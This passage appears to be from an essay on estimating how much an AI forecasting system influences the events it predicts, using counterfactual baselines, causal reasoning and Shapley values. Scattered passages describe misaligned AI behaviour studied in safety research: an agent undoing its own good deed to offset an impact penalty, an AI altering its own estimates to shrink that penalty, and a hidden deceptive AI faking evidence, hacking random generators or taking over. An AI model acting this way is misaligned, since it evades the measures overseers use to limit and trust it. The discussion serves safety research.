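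Repetition causes a different problem for the single-answer check. Suppose the managers ask the predictor about 2028 in ten different wordings and get much the same answer each time. Each single-answer gap would be close to zero, because the managers would still have the other nine answers, but withholding all ten could lower the probability from 60 to 54 percent.

Bengio and colleagues propose dividing A_safe among the answers, either as a fixed allowance for each release or as a running budget that each release draws on. Both methods require a rule for how the effects of separate answers combine, which the paper leaves to whoever designs a concrete system. The paper also has to assume that even an ideal predictor with its guardrail would stay below A_safe over a whole deployment, because the check on single answers doesn't guarantee this.

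A lab that forecasts AI progress has the same problem. For the 2028 question, the gap is 6 percentage points if the predictor withholds only that answer and 10 if it withholds every answer. The extra 4 points come from its answers to other questions, mostly everyday ones about experiments that nobody would think to check for influence on AI progress.

### An AI that nobody switched on

In both versions of the guardrail, the predictor still exists in the world without its answers. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, use a baseline that removes more, a world in which nobody has successfully switched the AI on. They wanted to make a powerful AI safe by giving it a reason to change the world as little as possible. Their AI maximizes

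U = u − μR,

where u measures its success at some task, such as curing one person's cancer. R is a penalty for its impact on the world, and μ sets the weight of the penalty. To calculate R, the AI compares the world given X, the event that it was switched on, with the world given not-X.

A probability given not-X is defined only if not-X has some chance of happening. But people who have built an AI will almost certainly switch it on. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore make the start depend on chance. The signal that starts the AI runs along a wire and through an unstable gas, which has a tiny probability of interrupting it and leaving the AI off. That probability can be as small as the designers like, as long as it isn't zero, because a conditional probability doesn't depend on how likely its condition is.

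The interrupted signal also makes the world without the predictor quite specific. The two worlds have the same history until the moment of the signal, including the money spent on the AI and any publicity about it. For the lab's predictor, this baseline would include all the investment and rivalry that building the system had set off.

Armstrong and Levinstein note in a footnote that if the AI failed to start, its designers would probably try again. The baseline would then be a world where the predictor starts a day late, and the gap would be close to zero however influential the predictor was. The question for p0 must therefore include the supposition that nobody tries again. It should also specify whether that supposition is evidential or causal. Armstrong and Levinstein mention this choice and use ordinary conditioning for simplicity.

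They suggest several ways to measure the difference between the two worlds:

- **Many variables.** Describe the world by millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of values.
- **Importance.** Take a wide range of goals that people might have, and calculate how much it would change their expected fulfillment to learn that the AI was on. If the AI has a low impact, this news should matter no more than other facts do.
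- **Detectability.** Calculate how much data about the world, perhaps 50 years later, an ideal observer would need to tell whether the AI had ever run. Armstrong and Levinstein compare a low-impact AI to an inhabitant of nineteenth-century London who left no trace.
- **Shape.** Compare the overall spread of possible futures, since a powerful AI pursuing a goal should make the future more concentrated. The usual measure of distance between distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, comes out infinite here because X is certain in one world and impossible in the other, so they would need a bounded measure.

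The comparison for an AI forecast resembles the method with many variables, but uses only one variable and one event. This makes it much easier to carry out, though tracking more variables would also reveal effects that cancel out in the final probability.

All four methods compare probabilities, not actual outcomes. Armstrong and Levinstein explain why with the example of an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The AI changed the result, but nobody could have predicted the change, so they don't want to count it as a high impact. Likewise, the predictor will accidentally alter countless details of the next few years, but the gap between p1 and p0 will include only effects that the world model can anticipate.

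Armstrong and Levinstein admit several problems with their proposal. Nobody knows the right value of μ, and a designer who lowered it gradually might go from an AI that does nothing to a dangerous one in a single step. The AI calculates the penalty from its own probability estimates, so it could change the penalty by modifying those estimates. They concede that low impact may be impossible once people know that the AI has done something, because the news alone might affect economic policy and the future development of AI.

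Their partial remedy for the effects of publicity is to put the AI in a box that hides whether it is active, so that any visible impact comes from its decisions rather than its existence. A lab can't do this with a predictor that its own staff consult every day. The comparison should also measure how investors and rivals respond to the predictor's existence, and the box would suppress that influence.

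Small impacts can add up across systems as well as across answers. Armstrong and Levinstein describe a laser that has to hit an asteroid heading for Earth. One AI calculates the horizontal coordinate and another calculates the vertical one. Each has to keep its impact low only in worlds where the other is switched off, and in those worlds the laser misses anyway. Each can therefore supply its coordinate without penalty, and together they deflect the asteroid. The designers want the large effect in this example, but a series of low-impact AIs could also produce a large harmful one. Making each AI indifferent to the others would help, though Armstrong and Levinstein call this "a patch for a particular issue".

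If ten labs each own a predictor, each lab might find only a small gap between the world with its own predictor and the world without it, because the other nine remain. All ten together could still have a large influence on the pace of AI research. Estimating that influence requires a comparison with a world where no such predictor exists anywhere.

### The date when the absence begins

A baseline also needs a starting date. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes three baselines for AI agents that should avoid unnecessary changes to their surroundings. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began work. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since then. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead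 of its latest action.

In one of the simple simulated worlds used to test these baselines on agents, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry person, who will eat it. An agent penalized for departures from the starting state took the sushi off the belt, because the person eating it would have changed that state. A lab would make a similar mistake if it used a forecast from before the predictor's launch as its p0. Suppose that forecast was 30 percent, and a new generation of chips has appeared since. The 30-point gap would then include the effect of the chips, which had nothing to do with the predictor.

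The inaction baseline avoids this error because the chips appear in both worlds. Its weakness showed up in a simulation where the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase that would otherwise fall off a conveyor belt and break. The vase was broken in the inaction world, so the intact vase counted as an impact. After collecting its reward, the agent put the vase back on the belt to let it break, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

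A predictor without goals has no reason to do this, but its owners might if somebody told them to shrink their gap. In the earlier example of a stolen model, the forecast leads the lab to tighten its security, and the easiest way to close the resulting gap would be to loosen it again. A regulator who uses the comparison should therefore not treat a small gap as a goal in itself.

With stepwise inaction, each action counts only once, when the agent takes it, so there is nothing to offset later. But a simple version misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage. Krakovna and colleagues solve this by running both worlds forward with the agent doing nothing further in either. The guardrail's single-answer formula also removes just one action, but the predictor goes on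 answering other questions in both worlds. A lab that asks for p0 with silence on one question should say whether the predictor goes on answering others.

Krakovna and colleagues treat never deploying an AI and deploying one that does nothing as two versions of the inaction baseline, and use the second. That choice is reasonable in a simulated world, where nobody reacts to the agent's existence. When investors and rival labs can react to it, the probability of a forecast event can differ by several percentage points between the two versions.

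*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of this research, describes the third baseline as one where the agent takes no action from now on. It notes that imagining a past event away requires counterfactual reasoning, while imagining a future one away requires causal reasoning about a choice that is still open. It also repeats an objection from the earlier work. A self-driving car approaching a bend will crash if it does nothing, so this baseline includes damage that would never have happened if nobody had built the car.

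Suppose the lab's predictor has been running for two years, and its answers have led the lab to buy thousands of chips and hire fewer researchers. If the predictor stops answering today, the lab still has the chips, so p0 might be 57 percent and the gap only 3 points. But if the lab has become so dependent on the predictor that its research would stall without it, p0 could be 38 percent, lower than the 42 percent for a lab that never had a predictor and kept its researchers. The five baselines are ordered by how much they remove, but the size of the gap need not follow that order.

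The right date for removing the predictor depends on what the comparison is for. Managers deciding whether to keep using the predictor need to know what would happen if it stopped making forecasts today. An auditor who wants to know how much it has already shaped the lab's plans needs to consider a world where it has made no forecasts since the launch. The 50 percent in the running example is based on this second world.

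### A world with no predictors

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a study of how to use predictive AI systems safely, recommends asking a model about a world where nobody ever sees its predictions, and ideally one without any other predictor models. This ideal case is the last baseline in the table. Removing a single model may not be enough, because others would be forecasting the same events and perhaps one another's forecasts. People would act on those forecasts, so the outcome would still depend on predictions.

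A world with no predictors needs some explanation for their absence. The study suggests three explanations for a related purpose, imagining a future without other powerful AI systems: a disaster destroys the chip factories, computing becomes much more expensive, or progress in AI stalls. These are poor choices for the 2028 question, because each would hold back automated research even if predictors had no influence on it. The resulting p0 would be too low, and the effect of a chip shortage, for example, would be counted as the predictor's influence.

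The study also points out that a disaster next year could stop people from building new systems but couldn't remove a powerful AI that already exists in secret. However the question describes the future, the model's probability that such an AI exists then will be at least its probability that one exists today. To get p0 for a world without any predictors, a lab would therefore have to suppose a different past as well as a different future.

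### Consultation and existence

A world where the predictor never existed lacks both the predictor's answers and the investment, rivalry and publicity that the predictor attracted. Comparing it with a world where the predictor exists and people consult it gives a gap of 18 points, but the lab can't tell from this how much of the gap comes from the answers and how much from the rest. To separate them, the lab has to ask the world model about a third world, where the predictor exists but has never answered a question.

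| World | Probability of automated research by 2028 | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Never built, rivals free to fill the place | 0.42 | |
| Built but silent on every question | 0.50 | 0.08, from existence |
| Built and consulted | 0.60 | 0.10, from consultation |

The two parts also add up on the log-odds scale, where existence contributes 0.32 and consultation 0.41 to the total of 0.73. A lab that flags forecasts when the difference in probability exceeds 0.10 would flag this one based on the total difference, but not based on either part alone. It would therefore report no problem if it checked only for the effects of the predictor's answers.

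Medical and social researchers call this kind of calculation mediation analysis. They use it to separate the effect a treatment has through an intermediate variable from the effect it has in other ways. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019) explains it as a path through three worlds, with the total effect divided between the two steps. It also explains that there are two possible middle worlds, and therefore two ways to divide the total.

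In the other intermediate world, the lab never built the predictor, but the managers somehow received the same answers. Armstrong and Levinstein consider a similar case, replacing their AI with a stand-in, such as a person, a chatbot or a generator of random messages, that might happen to send the same message. Suppose a human forecaster gives the managers all the answers the predictor would have given, and the probability of automated research is 49 percent. Then the answers account for 7 percentage points and the predictor's existence for 11. These figures differ from 10 and 8 because the managers are more willing to act on "60 percent" when it comes from an expensive predictor that they trust. That 3-point difference requires both the answers and the predictor, so it can be attributed to either.

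The built-but-silent world is the better choice for most purposes. A lab could create this world by building a predictor and not using it, whereas nobody could arrange for a human forecaster to match the predictor on every question. It also follows the order of the lab's decisions, since the lab first chooses whether to build the system and later which answers to release.

The consultation part matters when deciding whether to release answers. Stopping all use of the predictor's forecasts would remove 10 points of influence, but withholding only the answer about 2028 would remove 6, because the predictor would still advise researchers on their experiments. A regulator who ordered the lab to keep its forecasts secret might remove even less, since the managers would still read them.

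The existence part matters when a lab is deciding whether to build a predictor. A lab that promised to use its predictor only for medical questions would still set off the investment and rivalry that account for the 8 points. A lab that intends to consult its predictor freely should count the full 18. Once the predictor exists, withholding its answers does not remove the 8 points. Dismantling it may not reduce them much either, because rivals who hurried to build their own predictors would still have them.

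The same total can therefore call for different responses. If 16 of the 18 points came from consultation, the lab could greatly reduce its predictor's influence by changing how it uses the forecasts. If 16 came from existence, rules about releasing answers would make little difference, and the lab would have had to act before it announced the project.

Splitting the gap makes noise a bigger problem. The full gap of 0.18 exceeds the earlier noise threshold of 0.14 for independent errors, but neither of its parts, 0.10 and 0.08, does. The errors in the two parts are linked, because both parts depend on the estimate for the silent world. If the true figure for that world were 46 percent instead of 50, existence would account for 4 points and consultation for 14, although the total would still be 18. Before basing a decision on the split, the lab should use most of its extra runs of the world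 model on the built-but-silent question.

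## Why can supposing the predictor away mislead the model?

The without-predictor answer, p0, should exclude only the predictor's effects. But labs tend to build expensive predictors when money is plentiful, so a world model given the statement "the lab never built its predictor" may infer that money was probably short. That would lower its forecast of automated research, and the comparison would wrongly include the drop in the predictor's estimated influence.

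*Conditioning Predictive Models* calls this kind of reasoning back inference, because the model works backward from an observation to its probable cause. The result depends on the model's other information. For example, a model with little information about Evan Hubinger, one of the paper's authors, might infer from his leaving the San Francisco Bay Area that he went home to his family. A model also told that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer an earthquake. Likewise, a poorly informed model might attribute a missing predictor to a funding slump, while a model told that the lab had plenty of money might infer something stranger, such as a fire or a scandal.

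A prompt such as "suppose the predictor never existed" is ambiguous, because ordinary language has two ways of making such a supposition. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, illustrates them with the assassination of President Kennedy. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", because they know that Kennedy was killed. Few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have", because without Oswald's shot Kennedy might have survived. Similarly, "if the lab didn't build this predictor, another company did" is reasonable, since somebody evidently built the system that is answering the managers' questions. The comparison needs the second kind of supposition, about what would have happened if the lab hadn't built the predictor.

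### A worked example

A small invented model, separate from the 60 and 42 percent used so far, shows how large the error can be. Investment in AI is either booming or not, with equal probability. The lab builds its predictor with probability 0.9 in a boom and 0.3 otherwise. The probability of automated research depends on both the boom and the predictor:

| | Predictor built | Predictor not built |
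|---|---|---|
| Boom | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| No boom | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The predictor adds 10 percentage points and the boom adds 30, each regardless of whether the other is present.

Under an intervention, somebody sets from outside whether the predictor exists, so its presence or absence says nothing about investment. The probability of a boom stays at 0.5 in both answers:

p1 = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45

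p0 = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35

The gap is 0.10, which is the predictor's true effect.

Under conditioning, the model also updates its belief about the boom. The lab builds a predictor in 60 percent of cases, and three quarters of those cases are booms. It builds none in the other 40 percent, and only an eighth of those are booms. The answers become:

p1 = 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.525

p0 = 0.125 × 0.5 + 0.875 × 0.2 = 0.2375

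The gap is now about 0.29, nearly three times the true effect. The extra 0.19 comes entirely from the boom, which is much more likely in the first answer than in the second. Under the earlier noise threshold of 0.14, the lab would flag the forecast if the model conditioned but not if it intervened. Conditioning would also raise the ratio of p1 to p0 from 1.3 to 2.2, past the level that some courts treat as evidence of causation.

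Conditioning can also make the gap too small or reverse its sign. Suppose labs build predictors mostly when money is short, to avoid wasting experiments, so they build one with probability 0.3 in a boom and 0.9 otherwise. An intervention still gives a gap of 0.10. Conditioning gives p1 = 0.375 and p0 = 0.4625, as though the predictor were holding automated research back.

*A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) includes a computer-checked proof of an extreme case. A hidden cause with probability p determines two other facts, neither of which affects the other. Intervening to set the first fact leaves the probability of the second at p, but learning that the first is true raises it to 1. If labs built predictors and automated research arrived in every boom and only during booms, conditioning on whether a predictor exists would change the probability of automated research by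 100 percentage points, even if the predictor had no influence.

A lab can check for this error by also asking the model how probable the boom is under each supposition. Since the boom came before the predictor, the two answers should be the same. If the model gives 0.75 with the predictor and 0.125 without it, it has treated the predictor's absence as evidence about whether the boom happened.

### Asking for an intervention

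Asking for the probability given do(not built) helps only if the model has learned the predictor's effect, and it may not be possible to learn that effect from the data.

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) studies the problem for ordinary predictions, such as a lender's estimate that a borrower will default. A high estimate leads to a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the lender's system always gives the same estimate to borrowers with the same finances, nobody can tell from the records whether a borrower defaulted because of those finances or the interest rate. A model that ignores the estimate can fit the records perfectly and still be wrong about how a different estimate would affect the risk of default.

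They identify three situations in which the effect can be recovered:

- The system adds some randomness to its predictions.
- Predictions come in steps, like credit grades, while the outcome otherwise varies smoothly with the borrower's finances.
- The predictions depend on the finances in a more complicated way than the outcome does.

In the invented model, a few labs build predictors without a boom and a few don't build them during one, which provides some of the randomness needed to estimate all four numbers in the table. If labs built predictors in every boom and never otherwise, historical data would supply only two of those numbers, and the world model would have to estimate the other two without direct evidence. Few labs have ever built a predictor like this, so a real world model's estimates would depend heavily on general patterns in how labs and investors behave.

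Conditioning can sometimes be the right tool. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) answers counterfactual questions by conditioning alone, using a probabilistic model built for the purpose. Its authors agree that conditioning only on the observed variables will generally answer the wrong question. In the boom example, the model could include an extra variable for an outsider who cancels the project regardless of funding. Conditioning on that cancellation would give the correct p0 of 0.35. Bengio and colleagues (2026) also note that an intervention can be viewed as conditioning on an added variable, but their formal language doesn't yet include do(...) statements, which they leave to future work.

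### Letting chance decide

The chance switch that Armstrong and Levinstein propose avoids most of the problem, because whether an unstable gas blocks the AI's starting signal has nothing to do with investment. In the boom example, the probability of a boom would be 0.75 for any lab that had built a predictor, whether or not the signal got through. Conditioning on a blocked signal therefore gives nearly the same result as an intervention. Armstrong and Levinstein use ordinary conditioning and leave causal supposition to a footnote. This does little harm with a chance switch, but it could do a lot of harm when the predictor's existence depends on a lab's deliberate choice to build it.

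The switch only helps with a world where the lab built the predictor and it failed to start, not one where the lab never built it, because the decision to build was not random. The supposition also has to name the gas as the cause. Armstrong and Levinstein note that people who saw the signal fail would question their probability estimates, and a world model's estimates might shift too. Suppose the gas blocks one signal in a million, but a hidden fault or sabotage stops one start in a thousand. Given only that the predictor didn't start, the model should rate a fault or sabotage as a thousand times more likely than the gas.

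*Conditioning Predictive Models* proposes a method similar to the counterfactual oracle's random erasures. People commit to ignoring a prediction if a random number generator produces a certain number. According to the paper, the model might not treat the number as random, because a deceptive AI could have hacked the generator or tricked people into using a fake one.

### Saying what stays fixed

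A lab can also spell out the background in the question: "Suppose the lab never built the predictor, and investment in AI was booming in the year before the project began." Asking this for a boom and again for no boom, each with and without the predictor, gives the four numbers in the table. The lab then averages them using the same probability of a boom for both answers. Pearl gives the general formula:

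P(event if X were x) = Σ P(event | x, s) P(s)

The sum covers every possible state s of the background. With a probability of 0.5 for the boom, the formula again gives 0.45 and 0.35, using only ordinary conditional questions. The weights P(s) must be set before the supposition is introduced. If the model generates them after the prompt says there was no predictor, it will use 0.125 for the boom and the error will return.

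The formula works only if the background covers every important reason the lab's decision to build might be correlated with the event. Suppose the question fixes investment but not the quality of the lab's researchers. Good researchers make the lab more likely both to build a predictor and to automate its research, so the model may infer from the missing predictor that the researchers were mediocre.

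Holding too much constant causes the opposite problem. If the question holds this year's investment constant, the world without the predictor still includes money that investors provided because of the predictor, so the gap between the two worlds omits that part of its influence. The question should therefore hold constant the conditions from before the project and let later ones vary.

A model may also fail to follow such instructions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, told nine language models to answer questions from forecasting tournaments using only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. Some questions had been settled before the models' training data ended, so the models had probably seen the answers. Others were settled afterward. If the models had obeyed, they should have been about equally accurate on both groups, but the instruction closed only 48 percent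 of the gap.

To check that the later questions weren't simply harder, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had an average squared error of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024. The models' written reasoning rarely mentioned facts from after the date in the instruction, so reading it would not have exposed the problem. Models trained specifically for reasoning produced the cleanest explanations but had larger gaps than the others.

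The experiment tested whether models could ignore facts rather than imagine different ones, so it is only indirect evidence about p0. But a model that can't set aside what happened after the predictor's launch would probably give a p0 too close to p1, making the gap too small. In the boom example, a model that took the predictor's absence as a sign of a funding slump would make the gap too large. The two errors could cancel out, leaving a plausible gap based on faulty reasoning.

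### Why "never built" needs a full counterfactual

The Scientist AI's do(...) questions are about released answers and leave the past unchanged. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues count everything in the training data, and anything that could have caused it, as part of the past. Released answers belong to the future, so questions that leave the past unchanged are enough for the guardrail.

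Supposing that the lab never built the predictor changes the past, because the decision to build it helped to cause news reports that are in the training data. Supposing away the predictor's old answers can also change the past. If the lab retrains the predictor on records from its first two years of use, the data will include the effects of its earlier forecasts, which would conflict with supposing that it had been silent since its launch.

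To change the past without losing the evidence it provides, the model needs a counterfactual. Pearl describes the calculation in three steps, which he calls abduction, action and prediction. For the boom example, they are:

1. **Infer the background facts.** The lab did build a predictor, so the probability of a boom rises from 0.5 to 0.75.
2. **Change one thing.** Replace the lab's decision with "not built", and leave the probability of a boom at 0.75.
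3. **Recompute what follows.** The probability of automated research is now 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.425.

The three ways of supposing the predictor away give three different values of p0:

| How the model treats "not built" | Probability of a boom | p1 | p0 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As news (conditioning) | 0.75 with, 0.125 without | 0.525 | 0.2375 | 0.29 |
| As set from outside, ignoring that the lab built one (intervention) | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
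| As a change to what the lab did (counterfactual) | 0.75 | 0.525 | 0.425 | 0.10 |

The managers need the last row, because they live in a world where the lab built the predictor and shouldn't discard what this reveals about investment. They also have to take both answers from the same row. Subtracting the intervention's 0.35 from the 0.525 for their own world would give 0.175, which is too large.

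The intervention and the counterfactual give the same gap here only because the predictor adds 10 points in every case. If it added 20 points in a boom and nothing otherwise, the intervention would still give 0.10, but the counterfactual would give 0.15, because labs that build predictors are more often in a boom, where the predictor has more influence. Medical researchers make the same distinction between a treatment's average effect and its effect on the people who received it.

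The first step matters more when the predictor has already had effects. Suppose an investor gave the lab a large sum after the launch. Before the payment, the world model assigned a 40 percent chance that the investor would pay in any case, a 40 percent chance that the investor would pay only if the lab had a predictor, and a 20 percent chance that the investor would never pay. The payment rules out the last possibility and makes the other two equally likely. If the model then removes the predictor, there is a 50 percent chance that the investor still pays. Suppose that, without the predictor, the probability of automated research is 0.5 with the money and 0.3 without it. Then p0 is the average of the two, 0.40. A model that treated the payment as fixed would give 0.50, because it would leave out the predictor's role in attracting the money.

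*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), a study of this kind of reasoning in language models, points out that a counterfactual without the first step is just an intervention. Earlier tests often skipped that step by showing the models every relevant fact, which left nothing hidden to infer. A model could do well on those tests and still be unable to work out from a payment what an investor would have done otherwise.

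The second step should change as little as possible. Pearl discusses the sentence "Had Nixon pressed the button, a nuclear war would have started." The philosopher Kit Fine had objected that a world where someone had disconnected the button would be more like ours than a world with a nuclear war. Pearl replies that pressing the button doesn't require anybody to disconnect it, so the supposition shouldn't include a disconnection. Similarly, removing the predictor requires the lab to make a different decision, but it doesn't require a funding slump to explain that decision.

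The Scientist AI's design has most of the components for such a calculation. Its causal models give each variable a set of direct causes, a rule that combines them, and some random noise. A model could infer the causes and noise from the data, replace the rule for the lab's decision, and recompute the rest. But Bengio and colleagues require only interventions on released answers, and they would have to narrow their ban on changing the past. Investment made before the lab's decision should stay fixed, but investment made after it should be allowed to change, even if it has already happened. The model would also have to work out what rival labs would have done instead, which may be unclear even with a perfect causal reading of the question.

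### Suppositions that contradict the data

To find the probability of automated research given that the predictor never existed, the model divides the probability that both are true by the probability that the predictor never existed. Bengio and colleagues warn in their 2025 paper that if the data make it certain that the predictor exists, this becomes zero divided by zero, and the conditional probability is undefined. Any answer would then satisfy the training objective equally well, so training would not rule out a manipulative one. They compare this to the rule in logic that anything follows from a contradiction.

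Whether "never built" has a probability of zero depends on how the training data describe the predictor. If they include the predictor's own outputs as facts, "never built" contradicts them and has a probability of zero. If they include only press releases and news reports, contextualization records that people said the predictor existed, which could be true even if it didn't. Probabilities conditional on "never built" are then defined, but may describe a very odd world. The most likely explanation for hundreds of reports about a predictor that never existed could be that the lab faked it. Investors and rivals in that world would have reacted to the fake much as they did to the real predictor, so comparing the two worlds would miss most of the influence of the predictor's existence.

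Dividing by a very small probability also magnifies errors. Suppose the model gives a probability of one in a million that the predictor never existed. An error of one in ten million in the ratio's numerator would then move p0 by 10 percentage points.

Bengio and colleagues suggest that the guardrail reject questions whose premise is impossible, and perhaps those whose premise is very improbable. This would protect the system from contradictory questions, but it could also block the comparison between worlds with and without the predictor. The predictor's existence is among the facts to which it should assign the highest probabilities, so the guardrail might reject a question that supposes the predictor doesn't exist. Supposing that its next answer will be deleted avoids this problem, because nothing in the data contradicts that premise.

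The three-step counterfactual avoids dividing by zero because the model uses the predictor's existence as evidence in the first step and changes the lab's decision only afterward. The calculation therefore never uses the probability that the predictor didn't exist. As Pearl explains, replacing a variable's rule lets the variable take a value other than its real one without making the equations inconsistent.

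The lab could also avoid the contradiction by training a separate model only on data from before the project began, since these data don't show whether the lab would build a predictor. *Conditioning Predictive Models* discusses this approach for other purposes and notes that it sacrifices recent information. The lab would have to get both p1 and p0 from the older data; otherwise newer information about chips and methods would affect only one of them. The paper adds that even this model might treat its own existence as evidence. From its size and design, it could infer that AI development had gone well enough to produce it, and then predict worlds in which somebody builds a system like it.

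### What an unlikely supposition suggests to a model

Even a possible supposition can be so unlikely that the model predicts as if there were a hidden explanation for it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* gives the example of a model trained on data up to 2022 and told that a nuclear war happened in 2020. The model might base its predictions on a different past, as intended. It might instead treat the text as fiction, or treat the historical record as manipulated by a deceptive AI. The paper reports weak evidence of the fiction reading from an early language model in the GPT-3.5 family, which often judged newspaper articles dated after 2022 to be fake, even when it accepted the same articles with earlier dates.

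A language model might also detect that the supposition is a prompt somebody wrote, and predict how that person would have continued it. This is less of a concern for the Scientist AI, which gives probabilities for statements instead of continuing texts.

The study's most serious concern is a powerful AI that already exists in secret and can fake any evidence. Suppose the model assigns a one-in-a-thousand probability to such an AI, and the evidence it is asked to suppose would arise without faking one time in a million. If the AI would certainly fake that evidence, the model should be about 99.9 percent sure the evidence is fake. If the AI would fake it only one time in a thousand, the evidence is equally likely to be fake or real.

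A hidden AI has no obvious reason to erase the records of one lab's predictor, so this explanation should be much less likely for the "never built" baseline. The danger is greater for broader suppositions. The study warns that if a model has to suppose that everyone ignores powerful predictors, it might infer that a deceptive AI has already taken over. A p0 based on that world would not help estimate how much the lab's predictor had influenced its rivals.

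A lab can reduce these risks by giving the model an ordinary reason for the predictor's absence that has little to do with funding. For instance, the project might have lost an internal ballot by one vote, or its chief engineer might have taken a job elsewhere. Even these reasons carry some information, because a lost ballot suggests the managers had doubts about automation, and the engineer might have contributed to other research. So the lab should try several reasons and compare the answers. If p0 ranges from 40 to 44 percent, the choice of reason matters little, but if it ranges from 25 to 45 percent, much of the gap depends on why the predictor is missing.

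## Is there a fact about what rival labs would have done instead?

Even if a world model correctly handles the supposition that the lab never built its predictor, changing the lab's decision and leaving earlier investment alone, it still has to predict what everyone else would have done. If the predictor has led rival labs to spend more, release models sooner and hire more forecasters, then without it they might have moved more slowly, or one of them might have built a similar predictor and set off the same rush. Supposing only that the lab never built its predictor doesn't determine which of these would have happened.

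It leaves other details open too. The managers could have rejected the project before anyone outside the lab heard about it, or canceled it a year later, when rivals had already begun to copy it. The engineers could have stayed and worked on something else, or left for a rival. If investors funded the lab mainly to build a predictor, somebody might even read the supposition as removing the whole lab. Some invented answers to the 2028 question show how much these details can matter:

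| What the question adds to "never built" | p0 | Gap from p1 of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody founded the lab | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| The managers rejected the project early, and rivals slowed down | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| The managers canceled it late, after rivals had begun to copy it | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| The lab put the staff and money into other research on automation | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| The engineers left and built a predictor for a rival | 0.51 | 0.09 |

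With a threshold of 0.10, the lab would flag its forecast in every row except the last. The first row mostly measures the lab's influence, so a question about the predictor should state that the lab still exists.

The 42 percent used so far could be an average over such details. If the world model assigns a 60 percent chance to the early rejection and a 40 percent chance to the engineers joining a rival, its forecast is 0.6 × 0.36 + 0.4 × 0.51 = 0.42. That is sensible if the managers have specified how the predictor came to be absent and only other people's reactions are uncertain. If they haven't decided which absence they mean, the 42 percent mixes the answers to two questions. Running the world model more often would reduce the noise in the figure but wouldn't clarify which question they are asking.

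The same problem arises when researchers estimate how much each training example affects an AI model. Their methods often disagree, and they usually attribute this to approximation error. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, tested that explanation on an image classifier simple enough to calculate the influences accurately. The ranking of examples still depended on which change they measured. Removing an example gave a different ranking from increasing its weight, and letting the model adjust by a single step gave a ranking almost unrelated to the one from letting it adjust fully. A lab similarly has to choose whether to imagine rivals who have just noticed that the predictor is missing or rivals who have had years to adapt.

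### Two labs that replace or race each other

An example with two labs shows how strongly the gap depends on rivals. Suppose the probability of automated research by 2028 is 0.25 if neither lab builds a predictor and 0.60 if both do. Together, the predictors raise that probability by 0.35. The effect of removing one depends on the probability when only one lab builds a predictor.

In the first case, either predictor alone is enough to bring the probability to 0.60, perhaps because its results spread quickly through the field. If one lab had never built its predictor, the probability would still be 0.60, so the gap is zero for each lab. Each can truthfully report that its own predictor makes no difference, even though removing both would lower the probability by 35 points.

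In the second case, one predictor alone gives only 0.30, because most of the progress comes from the two labs trying to outdo each other. Removing either predictor ends the race and lowers the value by 0.30. The two losses total 0.60, more than the 0.35 that the two predictors together contribute. The losses overlap, like the earlier shares for the chips and the predictor, because the race needs both labs.

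The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation, is a popular way to make such shares add up. Each participant's share is the average amount it adds on joining, taken over every order in which the participants could join one at a time. In the first case, a lab adds 0.35 if it builds first and nothing if it builds second, for an average of 0.175. In the second case, it adds 0.05 if it builds first and 0.30 if it builds second, which also averages 0.175.

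| | Either predictor is enough | Rivalry drives progress |
|---|---|---|
| Neither lab builds | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One lab builds | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Both labs build | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Loss from removing one | 0 | 0.30 |
| Sum of the two losses | 0 | 0.60 |
| Shapley value for each lab | 0.175 | 0.175 |

This is no coincidence. If x is the probability when only one lab builds, each lab's Shapley value is

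½(x − 0.25) + ½(0.60 − x) = 0.175,

and x cancels out. Two identical labs will always get half the total each, whether they are substitutes or racing. That may be a fair way to divide credit or a bill. But a regulator who read "0.175" and closed one of the projects would be wrong to expect a fall of 17.5 points, because the probability would fall by either nothing or 30 points.

A better summary is the interaction between the labs, which is the probability when both build, minus the two probabilities when only one builds, plus the probability when neither does. It is −0.35 in the first case, which means that the predictors substitute for each other, and +0.25 in the second, which means that each makes the other matter more. Removing one lab's predictor lowers the probability by exactly its Shapley value only when the interaction is zero, which here requires x to be 0.425.

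If a world model gives the two cases equal probability, it will put the probability without one lab's predictor at 0.45, for a gap of 0.15. This is a reasonable average, but the true gap isn't 0.15 in either case. The lab learns more if it asks for all four probabilities (with both labs' predictors, with each alone, and with neither) under each account of the rivalry.

### The closest world without the predictor

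Philosophers have a standard account of what makes a counterfactual true. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, holds that "if A were so, C would be so" is true when some world with both A and C is more similar to ours than any world with A but without C. Roughly, C must be true in the worlds most similar to ours where A is true. Hájek reports in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* that philosophers agree on this account to an unusual extent, although he rejects it.

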